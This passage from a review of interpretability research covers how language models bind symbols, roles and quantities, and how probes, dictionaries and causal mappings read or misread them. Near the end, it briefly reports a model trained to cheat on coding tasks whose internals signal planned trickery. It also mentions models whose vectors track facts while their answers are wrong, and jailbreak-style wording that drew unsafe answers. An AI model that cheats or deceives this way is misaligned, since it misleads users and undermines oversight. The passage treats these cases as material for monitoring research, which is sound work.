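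In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked what makes a network learn abstract rules. They trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns and estimated the difference between the two patterns' vectors. They then measured how often editing the model with this difference made it answer by the opposite rule. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the model already completed new patterns correctly, but the edit worked only 5% of the time. It worked almost every time with 500 words or more, and 95% of the time with 100 words and ten rules.

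In another experiment, some words could appear only as A or only as B during training. The more words were restricted this way, the less often the edit worked, and when every word was restricted, it almost never worked. The network could then succeed by remembering which words were As. This fits the other studies, where models learn a shortcut if the examples allow it, and more varied examples make shortcuts less useful.

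More surprisingly, the edit also worked every time in a multi-layer perceptron with no attention, although that network took about twice as long to learn. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the design of the network. Their evidence is stronger for abstraction than for lookup. The perceptron always received patterns of the same length, with every word in its own set of input units, so it may not have needed to search for anything. Even the transformers they trained developed only the first of Yang and colleagues' three groups of heads. These transformers instead applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the end of the prompt until the right word was in the part that determines the output.

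### Pointers in Hinton's sense

The mark "drink 2" is a symbol by Hinton's 1988 definition because it takes up only a small part of the vector at the colon and lets the model find everything stored at "coffee". Training produced the mark without anyone designing it.

It is more like the arbitrary memory address that Hinton hoped to improve on than a reduced description, because it carries no information about coffee. The reflexive pointer is closer to what he had in mind. It contains enough information to pick out one particular word, but the model still has to go back to that word before writing it.

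A transformer keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens and can return to any of them, whereas Hinton's network had to overwrite a sentence to expand a clause inside it. Keeping these vectors takes more memory as the text gets longer.

Hinton also wanted such patterns to stand for whole clauses. McCoy and colleagues found single vectors that encode whole sentences, but did not trace a pointer to such a vector. The pointers researchers have traced so far lead to single words or to other pointers.

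## Can the internal states of a network be read as symbols?

The experiments so far began with a guess about one kind of structure, such as a list or a set of boxes, and tested whether a network's vectors fitted it. Reading a model's states is harder, because the reader starts with the vectors and has to work out what structure they hold. A symbolic reading needs three things:

1. *A vocabulary.* The reader has to know which vectors stand for what, for example which one stands for cats.
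2. *A syntax.* The reader has to know how the network binds those vectors, in order to tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".
3. *Evidence of use.* Editing a word or its role has to change the network's behaviour as the reading predicts.

McCoy and colleagues had all three for GPT-OSS, but only on text built from templates, where they could write down the words and roles in advance. For ordinary text, researchers have to discover both, and they have mostly worked on the vocabulary.

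### Features as a vocabulary

Many methods for reading vectors rest on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature a network encodes has its own direction in the vector space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the features present:

h = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)

Here h is the activation vector, c₁ to cₙ are the features, and e maps each feature to its vector. Some versions multiply each vector by a strength, so a feature can be present to different degrees.

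If the hypothesis is right, the reader needs a list of the directions. Sparse autoencoders are a way to find them without deciding beforehand what they mean. They assume that a network has many possible features, of which only a few are present at any moment. The autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths z, then rebuilds the vector from that list:

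z = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is one entry in the dictionary, the direction for one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second adds up the feature strengths, so raising λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at a time. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k strongest features. A person or a second language model then labels each feature from the text that activates it most.

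The Golden Gate Bridge feature mentioned earlier came from such a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening the bridge feature changed the model's responses, so they had both a meaning for that one symbol and evidence that the model used it.

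However, the dictionaries were incomplete. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such gaps as unpredictable. The model may therefore be representing a concept even if it is missing from the list of active features.

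Features also split as dictionaries grow. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The training objective encourages this splitting. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "cats" and one for "subject". With a separate entry for each, the strengths are 1 and 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single entry for "cats as subject", pointing halfway between them, can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. A large dictionary has room for such combined entries, so they may replace the general entry for cats. Someone reading the dictionary then sees several unrelated symbols, even though the network may be representing one word in several roles.

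### A list of features is not a sentence

Even a complete dictionary of features would give only the meaning of each feature. If the active features are "cats", "dogs" and "chasing", the reader still doesn't know who is chasing whom, because the sum of their vectors is the same either way.

Entries for pairs, such as "cats as subject" and "dogs as object", would settle that, but the dictionary would have to be enormous. The most detailed scheme that McCoy and colleagues tried for syllogisms had 1,772 roles. With 10,000 words, that makes 17.7 million pairs, while separate entries for words and roles would require only 11,772 vectors. For comparison, the dictionary that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used for the small language model GPT-2 had 24,576 features. A dictionary of 34 million entries could in principle hold all the pairs, but even the rare ones would have to appear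 in the training text often enough for the autoencoder to find them.

A dictionary with one entry per pair would also hide what the pairs have in common. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) examines a two-layer transformer trained to look up facts such as where Alice lives. For each fact, the first layer writes an address that is roughly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector. A dictionary with one entry per address could reconstruct the addresses well without showing that two of them concern Alice.

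A more recent method produces its lists in ordinary words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction. They measured how a small change to a vector in one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This average is a matrix, J. The lens then gives every token a score:

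lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top of the list shows which words the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the response. The basic lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, because each direction corresponds to a single token.

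Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (*A Bag of Concepts?*, 2026) tested whether the part of a vector that the lens picks out also encodes roles, such as who is acting. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the grammar and word order so that position alone did not reveal who was acting. They took the vector at the end of each sentence from three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and isolated the part that 16 lens directions could express. They then trained probes to tell whether a given person was the agent, a task on which guessing is 50% accurate.

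| What the probe could read | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| The whole vector | 97.5–98.9% |
| The vector without its lens part | 94.9–98.4% |
| 16 random directions | 58.9–64.3% |
| The lens part | 57.3–58.7% |

Nearly all the information about roles thus lies outside the part of the vector that the lens turns into words. But the probes that did well had not learned a general direction for "agent". When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs of people and tested them on a third, even the probes with access to the whole vector scored below chance. The researchers attribute this to how they set up the test.

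Their causal evidence is mixed. In the instruction-trained Gemma-3-27B, removing the ten most active lens directions at a person's own token cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, though the model could still tell which person matched a professional description. Removing random directions had almost no effect on accuracy about roles. This model therefore seems to need the lens directions to keep track of roles, at least at that token. The other two models showed no clear damage of this kind. Steering the vectors also failed to change the roles, but a check on whether the edits were strong enough failed too, so this failure is weak evidence.

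### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy propose that features look like a plain list because researchers have seen only part of a tensor product. In August 2026, they derived four common interpretation methods from the same formula: additive analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another.

They first fitted the formula to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six tokens. On average, the formula explained 94% of the variance in the networks' vectors, and the networks' decoders gave the right output for 99.97% of lists when given the formula's vectors.

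They then turned to six larger models and sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician". With 77 occupations and five verbs, there are 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 possible sentences. Three of the models are embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, typically for use in search. The other three are language models, for which they used the last layer's vector at the period.

| Model | Type | Variance explained by the formula | Feature quality, dictionary trained without labels | Feature quality, dictionary built from the formula |
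|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than the average vector. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because nobody trained the vector at the period to represent the whole sentence. But the sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, and the formula already gives each word in each role a fixed contribution. The unexplained 26% to 36% of the variance therefore probably depends on how the words combine, for instance on whether one person would plausibly teach the other.

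*Analogies.* As with the lists of letters earlier, the pairs that two lists share cancel out when one subtracts their vectors. Changing the second item of a list from 1 to 5 therefore always shifts the vector by

W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

where f₅ and f₁ are the fillers and r₂ is the role "second". If ⟨2 1 7⟩ is the vector for that list, then ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ should equal ⟨2 5 7⟩. In the recurrent networks, the vector closest to the result of such a sum belonged to the right list 99.2% of the time. Across all the models, taking the difference from the formula worked at least as well as taking it from real vectors.

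*Probes.* A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, plus a constant, for each possible answer. Normally researchers find the weights by training. Zhang and McCoy calculate them instead, and the earlier example shows how. The tensor product for "cats chase dogs" was (1.4, −0.8, 2.8, 2.4). Suppose that a network stores it with every number doubled and then increased by 1, as (3.8, −0.6, 6.6, 5.8). To find the subject:

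1. *Undo the transformation.* Subtracting 1 and halving gives (1.4, −0.8, 2.8, 2.4) again.
2. *Unbind the subject.* Multiplying each row of the table by (1, −0.75) gives (2, 1).
3. *Compare the result with each filler.* Its dot product is 5 with cats, (2, 1), and 1 with dogs, (−1, 3), so the answer is cats.

All three steps are linear, so they collapse into a single weighted sum. The score for cats is

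1 × 3.8 − 0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 6.6 − 0.375 × 5.8 − 0.375 = 5

For "dogs chase cats", the same weights give cats a score of 1, while dogs get 10. In general, the weights and the constant are

W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺ and b_probe = −W_probe b

where F lists the fillers, u is the unbinding vector for the role, I is the identity matrix, and W⁺ undoes W as well as possible. A probe for the object differs only in u, so probes that researchers usually train separately turn out to share most of their parts.

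The calculated probes mostly came close to the trained ones. On ModernBERT, they identified the subject 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for trained probes, and on EmbeddingGemma both were nearly perfect. Both kinds of probe also tended to do badly in the same places. For one network that reversed lists, the trained probe found the first item only 58.7% of the time and the calculated one 57.3%, although the network reversed every list correctly. So a network may still contain and use information that a linear probe fails to find.

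*Sparse autoencoders.* The weighted sum for cats as subject can also serve as a feature in a dictionary, because it is larger when cats are the subject than when they aren't. Zhang and McCoy built a dictionary with one such feature for each of the 159 pairs of word and role (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). They measured a feature's quality by how often it was more active on a sentence that contained its pair than on one that did not, with 50% as chance. The features built from the formula scored well on all six models. A dictionary trained without labels on ModernBERT captured 98% of the variance, but its feature quality was only 72.5%, so good reconstruction does not guarantee the features a reader expects.

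For the language models, dictionaries built from the formula reconstructed at least 98% of the variance, much more than the formula itself explained. Unlike the formula, which treats each pair as either present or absent, a dictionary reads each feature's strength from the actual vector. The feature for "judge as subject" may therefore be stronger in some sentences than in others, which an exact symbol system would not allow.

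*Activation patching.* If a model reads "the actor will see the student" and receives a vector from a run on "the linguist will see the student", it may continue as if the linguist had been the subject. According to the formula, the replacement vector is

vector for the actor sentence + W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

so one can calculate it without running the model on the second sentence. Zhang and McCoy compared the effects of calculated and real patches at every layer and token position in the three language models. The correlation was at least 0.9998 in each.

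These derivations show that the formula is compatible with all four methods, but three of them (analogies, patches and dictionaries of pairs) would work just as well in a network with an unrelated vector for every pair of word and role. The evidence for tensor products comes from the probes, which reuse the same fillers for different roles, and from tests on pairs left out of the fitting. The small networks' decoders were still right 94% of the time on average for lists containing a left-out pair. In the embedding models, the formula explained 95% of the variance in the vectors for sentences with left-out pairs, compared with 97% for other new sentences. Zhang and McCoy did not repeat this test on language models, although McCoy and colleagues had done something similar with theirs.

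Undoing W is also harder than in the example. In the recurrent networks, W compresses 4,096 products into 256 or 512 numbers, which would generally lose information. Zhang and McCoy found that an approximate inverse works anyway, but they have no principled explanation for why.

### Reading whole propositions

Zhang and McCoy knew the form of every sentence in advance. Someone who has only the vectors also needs to find out which facts they contain. An early attempt, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), used probes to check whether a model's vectors contained statements such as "the second beaker has 3 red" after the model processed a text about pouring liquids.

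In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt assembled the statements from smaller parts. Each text describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method should produce six propositions per text, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and WorksAs(Carol, secretary), from the vectors of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2.

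The vocabulary comes from four probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. At every token, each probe either picks a word from its list or reports that none is present.

The syntax comes from the tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found in 2023, which mark the items that belong together. To find which directions the tags occupy, Feng and colleagues took a text that pairs two people with two countries and moved the tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which country went with which person. Then they shifted a name's vector by a small amount x and its country's by y, and measured the model's average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). This is 0.5 when the model is guessing and rises only if x and y match as tags. The second derivative of F with respect to x and y gives a matrix that shows which directions match. The 50 most important directions, out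 of 5,120, were enough to capture the binding.

In the final step, the method matches each country, occupation or food to the person whose vector is most similar in those directions.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates and also tested them on stories and Spanish translations. Each score below is the number of propositions in both the true list and the method's list, divided by the number in either list. If each list has six propositions and they share five, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

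| Text | Asking the model questions | Reading its vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish, after training the model to give wrong answers in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because the facts remained readable in the vectors even though the model's answers were wrong. The method got all six propositions right for only 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish texts.

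This comes closer to a symbolic reading than a list of features does. Feng and colleagues tested the syntax separately from the vocabulary. When they replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the score on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, roughly the score for finding all the right words but guessing how to pair them, with three propositions right and three wrong. They also showed that the model uses the binding. When they swapped only those directions between two names, the model switched the people's countries. This worked even in texts with three people, although they had found the directions using texts with two.

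The syntax is still very limited. The method infers the relation from the type of word, so every country paired with Carol becomes the place where she lives, even if the text says she hates it. It cannot express that Carol hired Samuel rather than the reverse, because its tags mark only that two items belong together. The similarity scores also did not clearly separate the second and third people. The propositions repeat what the text says, so in these tests a person could have got them by reading it.

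*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) adds some of what is missing by using one index for the entity and another for the relation. If a text says that a nurse and a CEO live in different cities and that one of them is female, a learned matrix uses the vector at "female" to predict whether the word describes person 1 or person 2. On texts that matched gender stereotypes, the predictions were right 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Feng and colleagues' method.

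Another approach uses no fixed vocabulary. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that the outputs of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in a few paragraphs, and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

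Researchers can also edit these descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of its vector suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's vector. In about half of the attempts, the model ended the next line with a different word, most often "mouse" or "house".

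These descriptions are full sentences, so they have syntax, but the vector may not have the same syntax. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and does not require that each statement be true. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. A language model also tends to write grammatical sentences, so it could supply a subject and an object even if the vector contained only a list of concepts. One could test this by swapping the subject and object in a description, rebuilding the vector, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

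### What roles would add

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As the model began to answer an ordinary request for code, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Such a list is a useful warning, but it doesn't show who is tricking whom. Dawlah and colleagues observe that a plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model. A model that has noticed a user's scam could therefore produce the same warning as one that is planning its own.

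A reader who had a vector for the role of deceiver could unbind that role and see who fills it. The same vector would work for any filler, including a person or company nobody had anticipated, whereas a dictionary of role-filler pairs would need an entry for each possible deceiver.

Roles would also make a reading easier to disprove. A list of features predicts only what happens when someone adds, removes or strengthens a concept. A reading with roles also predicts what happens when two concepts swap roles and nothing else changes. If the model's behaviour stays the same after such a swap, either the reading assigns the wrong roles or the model doesn't use them.

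For ordinary text, researchers would first have to find the roles. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests that they might be able to do this without labels. The method divides a language model's vectors into separate blocks of directions. One block of 32 directions appeared to track a token's grammatical role, such as whether it was the subject or began a clause, and another block of 32 tracked its position. The grammatical block did not always follow linguists' categories, so researchers might have to learn the model's own roles before naming them.

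## When is a symbolic reading of a network wrong?

A method that learns a network's roles from data needs some flexibility, but if it is too flexible, it can find structure that the network doesn't have. A symbolic reading can also be wrong when the network encodes a quantity as a position on a curve, when its symbols are only approximate, or when its vectors are better organised than its behaviour.

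### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a network's vectors and is right 97% of the time. The network may encode parts of speech, or its vectors may encode only which word is present, and the probe has learned from its training examples that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much of the score could come from the probe.

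A control task keeps the words and the set of 45 part-of-speech labels but gives each word a label at random, so every "dog" might be labelled an adverb and every "the" a plural noun. These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

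| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was no more accurate than the others on real grammar, but it could have got most of its score by memorising. Results were worse for sentence structure, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. The control task gave every word a fixed rule, chosen at random: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. One probe scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the random rules.

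Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that its vectors make it easier to identify the word.

This also shows a weakness of the method, since the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, even when the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

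Researchers still use control tasks, but now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.26 in a slightly smaller Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

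### Mappings that can match any network to any algorithm

Causal interventions can have the same problem, even though they test how the network uses its vectors. A researcher first has to choose which part of a vector to overwrite. If they use a trained mapping to choose it, the mapping can learn the task, just as a probe can.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different vectors in every layer, that each possible output can be reached from some vector in each layer, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit.

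Roughly, if each input produces a unique vector, the mapping can recover the input from that vector. The mapping can then compute the algorithm's variables itself, along with the correct answer after an intervention, so the network only has to output that answer when given a vector the mapping has chosen to produce it.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be found in practice. They gave small language models prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second friend is giving. They trained a neural network as the mapping and used it to swap this variable between prompts. The match between algorithm and model was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

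One reply is to allow only simple mappings. With a linear mapping, the match was poor for untrained models and improved roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would expect if the match measured something real. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, and a linear mapping will miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

Testing on new cases works better. The complex mapping failed on prompts with names that had not appeared in training. It had learned what to do with particular names instead of finding a variable that works for any name.

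Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived mapping, since the mapping does give control over the network. But they argue that not every such implementation explains what the network does, because people want explanations that predict what a system will do in situations they haven't tested. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also succeed when the faces are replaced with arrows pointing up and down. Likewise, a language model that has learned a general algorithm for judging whether a price lies in a given range should still succeed when the price is in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict which of these variations a model will get right.

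### Simple mappings can fail too

A linear mapping does not guarantee a correct symbolic reading either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a mapping can link two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like a single variable. Its example is the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a subject determines whether its verb is singular or plural.

Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and later layers ignore it when choosing the verb. The second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so the network correctly continues both with "is". Now let a linear mapping define two new variables:

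u = first number

v = second number − first number

The man's sentence has u = −1 and v = 0, and the woman's has u = 1 and v = −2. Putting the woman's u into the man's sentence gives u = 1 and v = 0, which translates back to (u, u + v) = (1, 1). The second number is now positive, so the network writes "are". The mapping itself changed the number that controls the verb, which makes it look as though gender controls the verb.

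Sutter and colleagues found mappings like this in Pythia-1B, a real language model, using only a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. They also proved that a rotation alone is enough under stricter conditions.

Parasites can also support hypotheses more plausible than the one about gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that language models might have a variable for this carry. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional plane that seemed to contain it. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually worked. But when they removed the plane, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only dropped from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The plane therefore matters very little to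 addition, unless other parts of the model compensate for its loss. The same carry signal could also be linked to changes in the sum other than 10, although a carry into the tens column always adds exactly 10.

Another useful check on any supposed symbol is to see where the unedited vectors lie. In genuine subject-verb agreement, the researchers found that singular and plural subjects were already in separate regions, each of which produces the matching verb form. In the parasitic cases, both groups were in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that affected the output. The invented example has the same flaw, because both sentences start out on the "is" side.

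The edits to GPT-OSS described earlier are less exposed to this problem. McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula only to match the model's vectors, not to make the edits succeed, so the fitting did not reward linking unrelated directions. The formula also had to work for pairs of fillers and roles that did not appear together in the fitting data.

### When a quantity is a shape

Even a legitimate mapping may not yield discrete tokens. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. They found the circles by grouping similar entries of sparse autoencoders.

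A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic because adding days becomes a rotation. If Monday is day 0, day d has the position

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). Moving two days ahead means turning by two sevenths of a circle, or about 103 degrees. From Sunday, this turn passes Monday and lands on Tuesday, so moving into a new week needs no special rule.

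Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible. A location is reducible because latitude and longitude can vary independently, so it splits into two features. Dog breeds are also reducible, because they split into features that are active one at a time. A circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates are normally both active and each limits the values the other can take. A dictionary with one direction per feature would break the circle into pieces that mean little on their own.

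The researchers tested whether models use the circle by giving them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". At the day's name, they moved the vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. In one layer of Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

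Networks represent other quantities with more complicated shapes. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. The same year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model represents its count of the characters in a line of text as a position along a curve, which helps determine where it breaks the line. A symbolic reading with one token for each number would not show that 41 and 42 are neighbours.

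### Seven points or a ring?

A circle representing the days of the week contains points between Monday and Tuesday, which ordinary symbols for the days lack. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these points have meanings. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved a vector around the circle at an early layer and measured how later layers responded. The response changed little near each day and quickly between days, so one trip around the circle produced seven steps. The model acted as though it had seven states, each with some tolerance for error.

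They then looked for anything that might fill the gaps:

- *Time of day.* Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.
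- *Uncertainty.* In a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector did not settle between the two days. It stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle.
- *Ordinary text.* Vectors for the same day varied a lot between 16-word-piece excerpts from the web. Most of this variation came from the context shifting all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted the shift, the vectors formed seven clusters.

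The best-known example of a shape is therefore fairly good evidence for discrete tokens, though their arrangement also carries information. This is much like a combination Hinton wanted, in which each vector identifies one item and also shows what it resembles.

Gupta and colleagues point out that days are discrete, so their result may not extend to colours or other continuous quantities. Part of the seven-step pattern came from the model's tendency to predict the names of days, but a weaker pattern remained when they excluded those names. They also cite 2026 work showing that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations.

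### Do continuous fillers rescue the symbolic account?

If some quantities turn out to be continuous, Smolensky's formula can still describe them, because the tensor product doesn't require a filler to come from a fixed list. For example, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday can be bound to the role "day of departure", and unbinding that role returns exactly the same point. McCoy and colleagues note that the formula also allows a role to hold a weighted blend of fillers, or a filler to be spread over a blend of roles. Smolensky and others have developed such systems, called Gradient Symbol Systems.

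The account still makes testable predictions. A point on the circle should have the same effect whether it represents a departure or an arrival, apart from the change of role. If a network used a circle for departures and an unrelated curve for arrivals, the formula would fail on new pairs of points and roles.

Continuous fillers preserve the structure, but copying them can add errors. A program can copy a discrete token thousands of times without changing it, which is part of what makes symbols useful. If each copy of a point on the weekday circle adds a random error of about 5 degrees, the typical error after 25 copies is 25 degrees, nearly halfway to the next day. A network that carries out long, exact chains of reasoning must therefore correct its vectors from time to time, as Plate's clean-up memory does. The tolerance around each day in Llama might have a similar effect, because it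 keeps small errors from growing in later layers.

Whether continuous fillers make a symbolic reading wrong depends on what the reading claims. Continuous fillers are compatible with roles, binding and rules that work for any filler. They are symbols in the sense of discrete tokens only if the network also pulls them back to a limited set of values.

### Rules that depend on their content

Discrete tokens do not guarantee exact rules. Consider two arguments:

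- All mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. Therefore, whales are mammals.
- All mammals breathe air. Lizards breathe air. Therefore, lizards are mammals.

Neither conclusion follows from its premises. A purely formal system must treat the two arguments the same way, since they differ in only one token. But the first is easier to accept because its conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues reported this interference from world knowledge in both people and language models. They add that the statistics of a model's training data can also interfere with systematic reasoning.

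Small changes in wording can matter for similar reasons. Griffiths and colleagues cite cases in which unusual capitals, misspellings or a different tone led language models to answer dangerous requests unsafely. Someone who had inferred the rule "refuse requests of this kind" from a model's behaviour or its vectors would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

As models improve, such effects can persist without showing in their answers. Suppose a model scores an argument 3 if its form is valid and −3 if it is not, then adds 2 if the conclusion is believable or subtracts 2 if it is not. It calls the argument valid if the total is positive. The whale argument gets −1 and the lizard argument −5, so the model correctly rejects both. But if the standard logistic function converts these totals to probabilities, the model has a 27% chance of accepting the whale argument and a chance under 1% of accepting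 the lizard argument. Someone who checks only the model's preferred answers would find no errors and miss this difference.

Defenders of exact symbols can reply that a network might contain both an exact rule for validity and a separate store of facts, and mix the two results at the end. Its answers would then depend on content even though the rule does not. To test this, researchers need to intervene on the network. If they replace "whales" with "lizards" only in the part that handles the form of the argument, an exact rule should give the same result. They could start with the syllogisms that GPT-OSS got wrong, about a quarter of the total, and check whether its mistakes favour believable conclusions.

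An approximate symbolic reading of a network can be more useful than an exact one, as long as the reader knows where it is inaccurate. Geiger and colleagues explain the drawback of describing a network's behaviour exactly, mistakes included. Suppose a network compares pairs of pictures and gives the wrong answer for one pair. A symbolic program with an exception for that pair matches the network better than a program that simply checks whether the pictures are the same. But if we describe the network with the first program, it never makes a mistake, because the exception is part of the program. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate program.

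Hinton and colleagues warned that symbolic descriptions may capture only coarse features. In 1986 they also warned about local representations, in which every unit stands for a concept. Someone who has chosen every connection in such a network can more easily feel that they understand it, but if its behaviour comes from the whole pattern of interacting influences, Hinton and colleagues wrote, "this understanding can often be illusory". The warning applies equally well to features with neat labels.

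### Systematic vectors without systematic behaviour

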